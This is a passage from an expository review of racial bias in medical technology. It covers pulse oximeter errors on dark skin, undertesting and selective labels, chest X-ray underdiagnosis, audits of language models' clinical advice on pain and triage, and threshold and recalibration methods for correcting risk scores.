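Benner and colleagues think that recruiting more dark-skinned volunteers would only change whose readings are wrong. A device calibrated mostly on dark skin would read too low for people with light skin and set off false alarms. A more representative sample is one of the standard remedies for training-level bias, but here it would leave the fault in place.

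### Hidden low oxygen

Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues (2020) brought the issue to wide attention with *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*. They looked for occult hypoxemia, or hidden low oxygen, in which a patient's oximeter showed an acceptable 92% to 96% but a blood sample taken at about the same time showed less than 88%. At the University of Michigan, 11.7% of oximeter readings in that acceptable range hid low oxygen for Black patients, compared with 3.6% for White patients. In a second group, from 178 hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%. Physiologists had known of the effect for years. *Improving the Accuracy and Equity of Pulse Oximeters* describes earlier laboratory work in which common devices overestimated oxygen in people with dark skin when their levels were low.

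Most studies since then have used race as a stand-in for skin color and relied on blood tests that doctors had ordered for other reasons. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, measured skin tone with an instrument and took readings on a fixed plan. They tested five fingertip devices that England's National Health Service had given to Covid patients for home use. The 903 participants were in intensive care, so the researchers could compare 11,018 readings with arterial blood.

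At the same true oxygen level, readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 points higher in dark skin than in light skin. Even this small gap matters because many patients are close to the level at which they should seek help. With a warning threshold of 94%, the devices missed 7.6% to 62.2% of low-oxygen measurements in dark-skinned patients and 1.2% to 26.9% in light-skinned patients, depending on the model. False alarms were less common in dark-skinned patients.

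A device that simply added a point or so to each reading would produce this pattern of more missed cases and fewer false alarms. Lowering the displayed value or raising the threshold would correct that part of the error. But Martin and colleagues also found that the devices' ability to tell low oxygen from normal oxygen, whatever the threshold, tended to decline as skin got darker. Subtracting the same amount from every dark-skinned patient's reading leaves those readings in the same order, so it cannot restore that ability.

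### What a shift can and cannot correct

Benner and colleagues provide a formula that separates the two parts of the error. Let s be the reading, μ the average error, σ the standard deviation of the error (its spread) and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. The chance that true oxygen is below 88% is

P(true level < 88 | reading = s) = 1 − Φ((s − 88 − μ)/σ)

The averages and spreads come from a meta-analysis by Parr and colleagues, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*. The average error is 1.16 points for Black patients, with a spread of 4.48, and 0.44 points for White patients, with a spread of 3.80. At a reading of 94, the true level is between 88.4 and 97.3 for about two-thirds of Black patients and between 89.8 and 97.4 for about two-thirds of White patients.

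Suppose a hospital corrects the display for Black patients by subtracting 0.72 points, which makes the average errors equal. The table shows the formula's results for patients whose display reads 94 after the correction.

| Correction to Black patients' readings | Black patients below 88% | White patients below 88% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 7% |
| Subtract 0.72 points (equal average error) | 11% | 7% |
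| Subtract 1.7 points (equal risk at this reading) | 7% | 7% |

Equalizing the average removes less than half of the excess risk, because the true values behind a given reading are still more spread out for Black patients, and more of them fall below 88%. The larger subtraction equalizes the risks only for readings near 94. The same calculation gives a correction of 1.4 points at a reading of 92 and 2.1 points at 96, so the hospital would need a correction that varies with the reading, and a different one for each model of device.

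Even a perfect sliding correction would not show which patients are in danger. The formula predicts that about 10 of every 100 Black patients with an uncorrected reading of 95% have a true level below 88%. The correction lowers the displayed reading for all 100 to below 94%. Doctors would have to take blood from all of them to find the 10, and the other 90 would have a painful test they did not need. The reading would still be less informative for Black patients, which arithmetic cannot fix, so a hospital would have to accept either missed cases or extra tests.

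The absolute risks depend on the patients. *Impacts of Skin Color and Hypoxemia on Noninvasive Assessment* summarizes a large hospital dataset in which readings of 92 to 95 missed low oxygen in 7.6% of Black patients and 4.7% of White patients, well below the 14% and 7% in the table. The difference in spread also varies. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* cites a dataset of 151,070 patients with a spread of 9.1 points for Black patients and 6.3 for White patients, and *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* also found less precise readings in Black veterans.

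Among hospitalized children, however, *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* found that errors had the same spread in both groups, 5.0 points, and averaged 4.3 points in Black children and 3.5 in the comparison group. If the errors follow the same bell curve in both groups, subtracting 0.8 points from Black children's readings would equalize the risk at every level. A hospital therefore has to test its own devices on its own patients to learn whether a simple shift is enough.

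The errors are better established than how much harm they do. Parr and colleagues judged the evidence on clinical outcomes insufficient for firm conclusions, though patients with hidden low oxygen generally did worse than those without it.

### New sensors and slow guidance

A better light source could avoid both the shift and the wider spread. *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements* (2025) tested a prototype that uses lasers, whose light has almost a single wavelength. In this pilot study, readings barely differed between dark-skinned and light-skinned volunteers. Regulators have not approved the device for patient care. Benner and colleagues estimate that such sensors would cut hidden low oxygen by 83% in Black patients and 65% in White patients. These percentages are rough because they come from drawing a line through the averages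 for two groups and extending it to skin with no melanin.

Martin and colleagues point out that the international standard for oximeters requires tests on only 10 people and has no requirement on skin tone. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed stricter tests in *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, which recommends at least 150 participants, with at least a quarter in each of three bands of skin tone. The average error should differ between any two bands by less than 1.5 percentage points when true oxygen saturation is above 85%, and by less than 3.5 points when it is between 70% and 85%.

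Both limits concern the average error. The draft caps a device's overall inaccuracy across all participants, but it does not require the spread of errors to be similar in dark and light skin. A device could therefore pass and still give dark-skinned patients the less informative readings described above. Martin and colleagues also object to the 1.5-point limit, because differences no larger than that led to many more missed cases in their study.

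The guidance is not final. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed it as "under construction". Taylor (2026) reported in October, in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, that finishing it had become a second-tier goal for fiscal 2027, which the agency will meet if resources permit.

The errors also affect models trained on oximeter readings. *Bias in vital signs?* (2025) shows that the readings contain information about race that is mostly absent from the underlying blood oxygen. A model given heart rate, breathing rate and oximeter readings could infer patients' ethnicity with an AUC of 0.72, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When oxygen was measured from an arterial line instead, the AUC was 0.60.

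### Outcomes recorded only for patients who were tested

When an oximeter gives a normal reading despite low oxygen, the doctor has less reason to order a blood test, and without the test the low oxygen never enters the record. The outcome a model should learn is then known only for people someone chose to test, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. Developers often label untested patients as healthy, so those who are ill get the wrong label.

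Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, examined what happens when the rate of testing also differs by group. Let r(x) be the chance that an ill patient with characteristics x gets tested, and suppose the test is accurate. Then

P(recorded as ill | x) = P(ill | x) × r(x)

If doctors tested 60% of ill Black patients and 80% of ill White patients, whatever their symptoms, r would be a constant for each group, like the kidney multiplier. A hospital could then divide Black patients' scores by 0.6 and White patients' scores by 0.8. To find those numbers, someone would have to test a random sample of the untested patients, because the records do not show how many of them were ill.

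In practice doctors test some kinds of patients more than others, and then no division will work. For example:

One Black patient arrives with crushing chest pain and has a 3% chance of a heart attack. Doctors always test patients like him. Another arrives with unusual tiredness and has a 12% chance, but doctors test only a quarter of patients like her who are having a heart attack. The records therefore show a heart attack rate of 3% for both groups, and a model trained on them gives both patients the same score.

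A rule that uses only the score and the patient's race cannot move the second patient ahead of the first. A model with access to the symptoms could, but only if it learned from patients who were tested regardless of how they looked to the doctor.

The racial differences in testing that researchers have measured are modest. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias in AI* (Chang et al., 2024) compared emergency patients matched on age, sex, complaint and triage score. White patients received some tests up to 4.5% more often than Black patients. The study cannot show how many of the missing tests would have found disease, and a few of the extra tests White patients received may have been unnecessary.

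An audit that relies on the same records will not detect the problem, because it counts a missed illness as good health.

### Underdiagnosis in chest X-rays

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on large public collections of X-rays and measured underdiagnosis, meaning how often each model reported "no finding" for a patient whose record listed a disease. This happened more often for Black patients than for White patients, and more often still for some groups defined by more than one trait, such as Hispanic women. Such an error could send an ill patient home or to the back of the queue.

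The labels came from software that scanned radiologists' written reports, so the study measured only diseases that a radiologist had noted and the model missed. The results exclude diseases that both missed, and the true gap could therefore be larger or smaller.

In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning algorithms*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) questioned the original study's interpretation. The study applied one threshold to everyone, although the groups differed in how common each disease was and possibly in how accurate the labels were. Error rates can then differ even if the model reads each group's images equally well. If the model ranks Black patients' images as accurately as White patients', a separate threshold can equalize the rates of missed cases, just as a simple adjustment can correct an oximeter whose only error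 is adding a point to each reading. If the ranking is worse for Black patients, or the labels are wrong, a new threshold leaves part of the disadvantage in place.

In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in a newer type of model, which learns from images paired with text instead of from a fixed list of diagnoses. The models underdiagnosed marginalized groups more than board-certified radiologists did, and they underdiagnosed Black women at especially high rates.

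AI now also alters many images before anyone interprets them. Reconstruction software turns a noisy scan, taken quickly or with less radiation, into a clean one by filling in patterns from its training images. More than 80 FDA-cleared devices work this way, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (Wohlrapp, Bubeck and colleagues, 2026). If the patterns come mostly from one group of patients, the software might erase signs of disease in another.

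Wohlrapp and colleagues added realistic noise to chest X-rays, cleaned them with three kinds of reconstruction model, and ran the same diagnostic model on the original and reconstructed images. On the originals, the diagnostic model's error rates already differed by an average of 7 percentage points between the racial groups with the highest and lowest rates. Reconstruction did not change that gap by a statistically significant amount in any of the 36 combinations of disease and reconstruction method, but it significantly widened the gap between men and women in eight of them.

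The result for race is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because some racial groups were small and their estimates uncertain. When the researchers left out the smallest groups, some significant changes appeared. They also tried to reduce the bias by retraining only the reconstruction software. This had limited success, as expected if most of the gap comes from the diagnostic model. A hospital that has kept the raw scan can run it through different software later, but one that has saved only the cleaned image cannot recover what the software removed.

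## Racial bias in the clinical advice of language models

Language models learn associations with race from an enormous body of text, so their developers have no cost variable to replace or sensor to recalibrate. Some researchers who audit the models' clinical advice find that a patient's race changes the recommendations, while others detect no change. When race does make a difference, the models sometimes recommend more care for Black patients.

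### How text carries race into advice

A language model is trained to predict the next piece of text, so it learns which words tend to appear together. If most articles about a disease describe Black patients, the model will learn to associate the disease with Black patients, even if the articles exaggerate how common it is among Black people.

The text also contains medical claims that doctors have since rejected. Laboratories used the race multiplier for kidney function for years, and papers that recommend it still circulate alongside those that reject it. Other claims never had a sound basis. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Richard Young and Alice Matthews cite a 2016 study by Hoffman and colleagues in which half of the White medical trainees held mistaken ideas about how Black and White bodies differ. The trainees who held these ideas rated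 a Black patient's pain lower.

Unequal treatment can enter a model's training text even if no one states a belief about race. If doctors give Black patients weaker painkillers, their notes and case reports will reflect that pattern, and a model trained on them can learn it.

In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) tested how associations between diseases and racial groups pass from training text to language models. They used the Pile, an 825-gigabyte public collection of English text, because the Pythia and Mamba model families were trained only on it. They counted how often words for 89 diseases appeared within 250 tokens (word fragments) of words for six racial or ethnic groups. They then measured the probability each model assigned to sentences of the form "[disease] patients are usually [group] in America", in ten wordings, and ranked the groups for each disease. For 15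 of the diseases, they could compare these rankings with real rates from a national health survey.

Their measure of agreement between two rankings was Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Identical rankings have a tau of 1, reversed rankings −1 and unrelated rankings about 0. For example:

Five racial groups form 10 pairs. If a model puts 6 of the pairs in the same order as the real disease rates and 4 in the opposite order, tau is 0.2.

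White people were mentioned most often near 87 of the 89 diseases, although Indigenous people often had the highest real rates. The models' rankings had almost no correlation with the real rates (tau near zero), regardless of model size.

At least for race, the link between the text and the models was weaker than the study's abstract suggests. The models' rankings usually matched the text better than they matched real disease rates, but mainly for gender. The racial group that a model ranked first for a disease often differed from the group that appeared most often near that disease in the text. One reason may be the crude word counts, which could not separate "white" in "white blood cells" from "White" as a race. The study is good evidence that the models' racial associations do not match real disease rates, but weaker evidence that simple word counts explain those associations.

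Companies rarely disclose what their models were trained on, so outsiders cannot compare most commercial models' outputs with their training data. *Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) instead compared GPT-4's outputs with racial associations in datasets that developers often use.

*Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) tested the effect of training text more directly by comparing models trained on two general web collections and a healthcare collection of 89 billion tokens. Models trained on the healthcare text recommended opioids too often for American Indian or Alaska Native patients and for Middle Eastern or North African patients. The models trained on web text showed different patterns. Choosing medical sources therefore changed the bias but did not remove it. These results do not concern Black patients.

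### What alignment training changed

Chen and colleagues also compared open models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, before and after alignment, which trains a model further on example answers and human preferences. None of the alignment methods brought the models' rankings closer to real disease rates. Across all the publicly available models they tested, the highest tau between a model's rankings and the real ones was 0.33, and the median was −0.05.

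Two common methods, training on example answers and training on pairs of better and worse answers, hardly changed Llama 2's racial rankings. The average rank correlation (tau) between the original and adjusted versions was at least 0.8, so about nine in ten pairs of groups stayed in the same order. The rankings shifted more in the chat version, which had learned from human feedback, and in a version with extra training on medical text, but neither version became more accurate.

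Every adjusted version of the largest Llama 2 model favored the Black group less in English. But alignment mostly affected rankings in the language of the preference data, and rankings in other languages changed little. Chen and colleagues infer that the original training text affects what a model associates with each group more than alignment does.

This is a stronger test than one of an output-level constraint, because alignment changes the model itself. It is still limited as evidence about advice, because the models date from 2023 and 2024 and the researchers measured the probability of a sentence rather than what the models recommended. A model can contain a stereotyped association and still recommend the right treatment, so audits have to examine its recommendations.

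### The first audits

Early audits found obvious faults. In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye and colleagues (2023) asked four commercial models nine questions about racial misconceptions in medicine, five times each. According to Young and Matthews, every model repeated some debunked claims, and the answers varied between runs. Zack and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to write patient cases and found that it overrepresented Black patients in cases of conditions stereotypically associated with them.

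Yang and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 real cases, and the models predicted higher costs and longer hospital stays for White patients. Such predictions could be accurate, since Obermeyer and colleagues found that care for Black patients at the hospital they studied cost less than care for equally ill White patients. But using predicted cost to decide who needs help would do harm.

The earliest evidence on pain treatment comes from Q-Pain, a set of test cases that Logé and colleagues released in 2021. They found that GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated patients differently depending on race and gender. Those models came before developers trained models to follow instructions, so the result shows that a model can learn the disparity from text, but it is weak evidence about current systems.

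### Stereotyped patients from reasoning models

Newer models work through a problem in writing before they answer, which might make them rely less on stereotypes. Docking, Li and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) by repeating Zack and colleagues' experiment with OpenAI's o3-mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Each model wrote 1,000 patient cases for each of 18 medical conditions, 36,000 cases in all. The researchers compared each racial group's share of these patients with published US figures. If 40% of real patients with a condition are Black but 60% of the model's patients are, the error is 20 percentage points.

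| Model | Median excess of Black patients | Conditions with a racial error above 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (from Zack and colleagues) | 15 points | 12 of 18 |
| o3-mini | 44 points | 14 of 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31 points | 16 of 18 |

Reasoning did not help and may have made the problem worse. Docking and colleagues read DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for 20 of the cases and found mentions of links between diseases and groups, with phrases such as "more prevalent in", but no examination of actual rates. The comparison with GPT-4 is loose because the researchers did not rerun GPT-4 alongside the newer models.

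Part of the excess may come from the task, because a model asked for one patient may pick the most typical one every time. If 60% of patients with a disease belong to one group, such a model will produce a set of cases in which 100% do, even though each case is plausible by itself. A medical school that taught with these cases would still give its students a distorted picture of who gets the disease.

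The distortion could also affect diagnosis. Bayes' rule, which relates a conditional probability to its reverse, shows how a belief about who has a disease implies a belief about each patient's risk:

P(disease | Black) / P(disease | White) = [P(Black | disease) / P(White | disease)] × [P(White) / P(Black)]

For example:

Suppose a town has 15 Black residents for every 85 White residents, and 40% of the patients with a certain disease are Black. Black residents are about 3.8 times as likely as White residents to have the disease. If a model's estimate of the share of patients who are Black were 84%, the implied ratio would be about 30.

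A model that carried this exaggeration into diagnosis would suggest the disease too readily for Black patients and might miss it in White ones. Docking and colleagues did not test whether models do this. They measured how often models depict each group, which is neither a paired difference nor a need gap.

### Audits in which race changed the advice

Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) ran the largest audit of recommendations. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each repeated with 32 different patient backgrounds but the same clinical details, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations (Mount Sinai, *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, 2025).

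*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarizes results from nine models, which more often directed patients labeled as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+ toward urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments. The largest effect was on sexual and gender minorities. The models recommended mental health assessments for some of these patients six to seven times as often as for other patients. They also recommended advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes. These patterns appeared in every model and remained after correction for the number of comparisons. Neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines justified them.

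Treatment advice in psychiatry changed in the other direction. Bouguettaya, Stuart and Aboujaoude (2025) gave four models ten psychiatric cases in three versions that omitted the patient's race, implied it, or stated that the patient was African American. Two psychologists rated the 120 answers. The diagnoses hardly changed, but the models often proposed worse treatment when the case stated or implied the patient's race. The study is small, and its results depend on the two raters' judgment of free-text treatment plans.

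FairMedQA, a benchmark of 4,806 question pairs built from 801 clinical cases, measures whether models still choose the correct answer when the patient's identity changes. Young and Matthews report that accuracy differed by 3 to 19 percentage points across demographic groups in the twelve models tested. These gaps are not the effect of race alone, because the developers used a language model to write social backgrounds designed to push the answer toward right or wrong. For example:

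GPT-4o answers two versions of a question about how a cancer drug works, both describing a man who develops hearing loss after chemotherapy. It answers correctly when the man is White, lives in an affluent suburb and receives care at a renowned cancer center, but incorrectly when he is Black, has a low income and sees a different doctor at each visit.

None of these details affects how the drug works, so a good model should ignore them all. But the test does not show whether the model reacted to the man's race, his income or the account of his care. It is more a search for a model's weak points than an estimate of how often race changes ordinary advice.

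### Why more urgent care can still be a fault

Omar and colleagues' finding does not fit the familiar pattern in which Black patients receive less care. More care can still harm the patient. An unnecessary procedure carries risks such as bleeding and infection, and an urgent visit costs time and money. A needless mental health assessment may also lead the next doctor to treat a physical complaint as psychological. For example:

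Two patients have mild chest pain after lifting boxes, and their heart tests are normal. A model recommends sending the White patient home with advice and threading a catheter into the Black patient's heart. The Black patient receives more care, but also faces the risks of a procedure she does not need.

The two versions of a case describe the same illness, so if guidelines support only one of the model's recommendations, the other is wrong no matter which patient receives it.

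Some extra caution could be right with real patients. The care-management study found that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, and doctors may not have recorded all of their illnesses. If a Black patient's chart understates her illness, a model that sends her to urgent care more readily might narrow the need gap by accident. A vignette cannot show this, because its author gives both patients the same illness.

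A hospital can correct for incomplete charts by measuring how much they understate need and adjusting its thresholds to match. An unexplained change in a language model's advice when a patient is described as Black isn't based on such a measurement. The change may be too large for one condition and too small for another, and it may be the wrong kind of change, such as a psychiatric referral for a patient who needed a blood test.

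### Pain care without a detectable disadvantage

Doctors have to interpret what patients tell them about their pain because no blood test can measure it. Decades of US research show that Black and other minority patients receive less pain treatment than White patients. If language models directly copied the disparities in human care, their advice about pain would be a likely place to find them.

Cameron Young and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 and Gemini 40 real hospital cases, each rewritten for every combination of race and sex. Neither race nor sex influenced the models' pain ratings or opioid recommendations. Young and Matthews, who were not part of that group, extended the test in November 2026 to 17 models in 24 configurations, for instance with reasoning on or off. They used six cases of their own and 50 from Q-Pain, and indicated the patient's race with either a label or only a name.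 Each model rated the pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give an opioid, or how strong a dose.

Researchers made 1,386 comparisons with a White man who had the same condition. With so many tests, some differences will look significant by chance, so they corrected for the number of tests. No difference remained statistically significant after the correction.

Failing to find a difference does not prove that none exists, so they also calculated how large a difference the data could rule out. Every difference in pain ratings fell within one point, and 237 of the 238 comparisons on the Q-Pain cases fell within a quarter of a point. The results for opioid decisions are less conclusive. The table shows how many of the 238 comparisons the data could confine to each margin, in percentage points.

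| Decision | Within 5 points | Within 10 points | Margin that covers every comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer an opioid | 170 | 229 | 16.3 points |
| Recommend the high dose | 118 | 222 | 15.7 points |

On the six original cases, the first part of the study could not rule out differences of about 20 points in how often the models recommended strong opioids. The Q-Pain cases also provide little evidence about borderline patients, for whom a doctor might reasonably decide either way and bias can more easily affect the decision. The expert who wrote the cases considered a low-dose opioid the right answer in all 50, and in 9 of the 17 configurations tested on them, the model offered the White man an opioid at least 95% of the time.

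A milder correction, applied separately within each model, left six significant differences, all in favor of Black patients. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning offered opioids to Black men 10.3 percentage points more often than to White men, and to Black women 10.0 points more often. The other four differences were in pain ratings and ranged from 0.15 to 0.17 points. All six appeared only when the case stated the patient's race. Young and Matthews suggest that alignment training may have taught models to respond carefully to an explicit racial label, but they did not test this.

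The choice of model affected recommendations far more than the patient's race did. On the Q-Pain cases, one model recommended the high dose for the White man 6% of the time, and another did so 93% of the time. This variation could create a racial disparity even if no model's recommendations depended on race. If clinics with mostly Black patients used a model that rarely recommended high doses, those patients would receive less pain relief than patients elsewhere, and auditing each model separately would not reveal the disparity.

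### Triage judged by patients' outcomes

Most audits can show that advice changed, but not whether the change would have harmed patients. To assess harm in emergency triage, Jarrett and colleagues (2026) compared changes in priority with patients' outcomes. According to Young and Matthews, models made harmful changes when prompts included a patient's psychiatric history, homelessness, substance use, age or frequent visits, but not when they included race, language or insurance.

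The result is reassuring about direct reactions to race, but it doesn't rule out indirect bias. If Black patients in a city are more likely to be homeless, a model that wrongly lowers the priority of homeless patients will harm a larger share of Black patients. Hiding or changing the patient's race would not prevent this harm.

### Bias in the wording of clinical notes

The language that doctors use about a patient can work in the same indirect way. *Artificial Intolerance* tested nine models released between 2025 and early 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.0 Flash, on cases of sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. The researchers wrote a neutral version of each case and then added up to 21 stigmatizing phrases without changing any test result or vital sign. Some phrases cast doubt on the patient, others blamed or disparaged them. For example:

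A neutral note records that a patient still has 10/10 pain, while in the stigmatizing version he "is insisting" that his pain is still a 10.

The models chose from four treatment options. For sickle cell pain, these ranged from a non-opioid injection to a high dose of a strong opioid. The researchers gave the least responsive option 0 points, the two intermediate options 50 each, and the most comprehensive 100.

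All nine models recommended less intensive care when given the stigmatizing notes. A single stigmatizing sentence was enough to shift their decisions, and each additional sentence increased the effect. Language that expressed doubt reduced treatment the most, especially for fibromyalgia, which has no objective test that could refute the doubt.

The researchers also varied the patients' names, ages, sex and race, and these changes had far smaller effects than the wording. All the sickle cell patients were Black, so the researchers could compare races only in the other three conditions.

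How much this contributes to racial bias depends on whose notes contain such language. The study cites Beach and colleagues (2025), who found racial bias in how clinicians' notes portray patients' credibility. Let q be the share of a group's notes that contain a stigmatizing sentence and δ the amount by which the sentence reduces the chance of receiving a treatment. If the sentence has the same effect on everyone, the resulting gap is

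Gap in treatment = (q for Black patients − q for White patients) × δ

For example:

Suppose a certain kind of sentence in a patient's notes lowers the chance of strong pain relief by 20 percentage points, and it appears in 15% of notes about Black patients and 10% of notes about White patients. Black patients would then receive strong pain relief 1 percentage point less often because of the wording, even though changing the stated race in any single note would have no effect.

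An average loss of one point is small, but all of it falls on the patients whose notes contain the sentence. The size of the real gap is unknown because the study used invented cases with more concentrated stigma than many real notes.

### Why the audits disagree

The tasks differ in how many choices they leave to the model. A request to describe a patient with lupus makes the model choose the patient's race. A pain vignette gives the patient's race, and the clinical details usually determine the answer. In Q-Pain, differences between cases accounted for 79% to 99% of the variation in pain ratings, leaving little room for race to affect them. A long psychiatric treatment plan leaves many more choices open, and a reader may notice that a plan is worse in ways a single number would not capture.

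Newer models may also have improved. The Q-Pain cases are the closest thing to a repeated test. GPT-2 and GPT-3 showed racial differences on them in 2021, and the models of late 2026 did not. Young and Matthews think that instruction tuning and alignment have probably removed the most direct form of this bias from short tasks. But the prompts and answer formats also changed between the two studies, so better models may not fully explain the difference. Progress has also been uneven, since o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 produced stereotyped patients.

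An audit's result can also depend on how the auditor signals race. Tonneau and colleagues (2026) analyzed 14.8 million prompts and found that different cues for the same group changed models' answers in ways that overlapped only partly. Names suggest age, class and region as well as race. In Young and Matthews' first set of cases, Google's Gemma 3 seemed to rate the pain of every other group slightly higher than that of White men. Almost all of the difference came from one of the two White men's names, Greg Baker. The other, Todd Walsh, received ratings like everyone else's. If the researchers had used only Greg Baker, they could have mistaken an effect of that name for an effect of race.

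Prompt format also affects the results of bias tests. When Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain rating in a pilot test, two of the four models copied it every time, and the other two copied it in 83% and 61% of answers. An audit that includes the patient's rating could find equal pain ratings across races without the model having assessed anyone's pain. The main test required short, structured answers with a one-sentence reason, which may also hide bias that would appear in a longer reply. In a test by Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) that covered hiring, lending and medical triage, asking models to rank people instead of rating them changed the results about as much as changing the names did.

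Published studies probably overrepresent findings of racial bias. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review from 2025, found racial or ethnic bias in 10 of the 11 studies that looked for it, and warns that researchers publish negative results less often. Many audits also don't check how often a model changes its answer when given the same prompt again, which makes a small difference between racial groups hard to interpret.

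The null result in pain care is convincing for pain ratings in short, tidy cases, and Jarrett and colleagues' study suggests that it may extend to some triage decisions. Neither result contradicts Omar and colleagues' findings, which cover many more kinds of decision and partly concern extra care. The evidence that current models routinely give Black patients less care because of a racial label is weak. There is much stronger evidence that they react to stigmatizing language, although it comes mainly from one set of invented cases.

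### Patients whose charts understate their illness

The audits by Omar and colleagues, by both pain-care teams and by the psychiatric researchers measure only a paired difference. They hold the illness fixed and change the patient, so they say nothing about a need gap. Jarrett and colleagues come closer because they use real outcomes, but their finding about race also concerns what happens when that information changes. A model could pass all of these tests and still leave sicker Black patients with the same advice as healthier White patients. For example:

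A Black woman and a White woman have charts that list mild fatigue and no diagnoses. The White woman is healthy, but the Black woman has heart failure, and no doctor has ordered the test that would show it. A model's advice to both women is to rest and come back in a month, and the advice would be the same if their races were swapped.

The Black woman still goes without treatment for a serious illness even though the paired difference is zero. To detect this kind of gap, researchers would have to run a model on unaltered charts and compare the health of Black and White patients who received the same recommendation. They would have to measure health with tests or later outcomes that do not depend on what doctors wrote in the charts.

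## Adjusting scores and thresholds after training

A hospital that finds a need gap in its risk tool can change how it uses the scores without changing the tool itself. It needs only the scores, race and recorded outcomes of past patients. This correction can completely remove some bias from training, but it does little to correct bias that has erased differences between patients from their scores.

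### How post-processing works

The simplest method gives each racial group its own threshold. An analyst takes the past patients who turned out to be ill, sorts them by score within each group, and finds the cut-off that would have caught the desired share. For example:

A hospital wants to catch 80% of ill patients in each group. In its records, 80% of ill White patients scored above 60 and 80% of ill Black patients scored above 45, so it sets the thresholds at 60 and 45.

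Setting a separate threshold for each group can achieve equal opportunity (equal sensitivity), but false positive rates may still differ. Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 credit scores from 2003 to estimate how much profit a lender would make under different threshold rules. A single threshold for everyone yielded 99.3% of the maximum profit, but among people who would not have defaulted, Black people had a much harder time qualifying than others. Equal opportunity yielded 92.8%, and equalized odds, which also requires equal false positive rates, yielded 80.2%.

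Group recalibration changes the scores instead of the thresholds. The analyst sorts past patients by score and race, counts how many in each set fell ill, and replaces the score with that rate. If the tool predicted a 15% risk for a set of Black patients and 20% of them fell ill, their new score is 20%. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, prove that once the scores match recorded outcomes within each group, one threshold minimizes the cost of errors in every group:

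t = cost of a needless flag / (cost of a needless flag + cost of a missed patient)

If missing an ill patient is nine times as bad as flagging a healthy one, the hospital should flag everyone whose risk is above 10%. Recalibrating each group's scores and then applying this threshold gives the same result as setting a separate threshold for each group on the old scores, as long as recalibration keeps each group's patients in the same order.

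Recalibration usually leaves error rates unequal across groups, because of the conflict between calibration and equal error rates that Kleinberg and colleagues and Chouldechova proved. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, showed that this conflict can be avoided in settings such as tax compliance, where an institution can change people's behavior by changing rewards and penalties. Patients do not choose their illnesses in response to a threshold, so a hospital still has to choose between calibration and equal error rates.

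Equalizing both error rates often requires chance. The method that Hardt and colleagues proposed starts from each group's ROC curve, a graph of sensitivity against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. It has four steps:

1. Draw the curve for each group from past patients.
2. Fill in any dips with straight lines. A hospital can reach a point on such a line by choosing at random between two thresholds.
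3. Find the region that lies under every group's curve, and pick the point in it with the lowest cost of errors.
4. Give each group the thresholds that produce this point. Where a group needs two, flag everyone above the higher one, nobody below the lower one, and a fixed share of the patients in between, chosen at random.

If the tool gives only a yes-or-no flag, there is no threshold to adjust, so the method sets two probabilities for each group: the chance that a flagged patient keeps the flag, and the chance that an unflagged patient gets one.

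Because the chosen point lies under every group's ROC curve, the corrected tool performs no better for any group than for the one whose patients it ranks least accurately. Hardt and colleagues see some merit in this, since the institution now bears the consequences of its poor predictions and has a reason to collect better data. Cruz and Hardt relax the requirement by letting error rates differ slightly between groups, which can remove the need to randomize decisions.

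### The limit on any correction

Let H = 1 for a patient in high need, S for the score, A for the racial group and D for the corrected decision. Post-processing sets D from S, A and possibly a coin flip. Among patients with the same score and race, the decision is therefore independent of need:

D ⊥ H | S, A

It follows that, for every possible rule,

P(H = 1 | D = 1, S = s, A = a) = P(H = 1 | S = s, A = a)

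If 16% of the Black patients with a certain score are in high need, about 16% of those the hospital flags at that score will be too. The hospital can flag more or fewer of these patients, but it cannot use their shared score to pick out the ones in high need. Changing the threshold moves a group along its ROC curve, and choosing randomly between two thresholds reaches the straight line between their points on the curve, but no rule based only on score and group can get above the curve and these lines.

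The statistician David Blackwell proved a general version of this in the early 1950s. If someone can produce one signal from another by discarding detail or adding noise, nobody can make better decisions with the degraded copy than with the original, whatever their goals. Conversely, if one signal is at least as useful as another for every decision, the other is a degraded copy of it. A score is a degraded copy of the chart, so a hospital that keeps only the score and the patient's race loses whatever else the chart showed about need.

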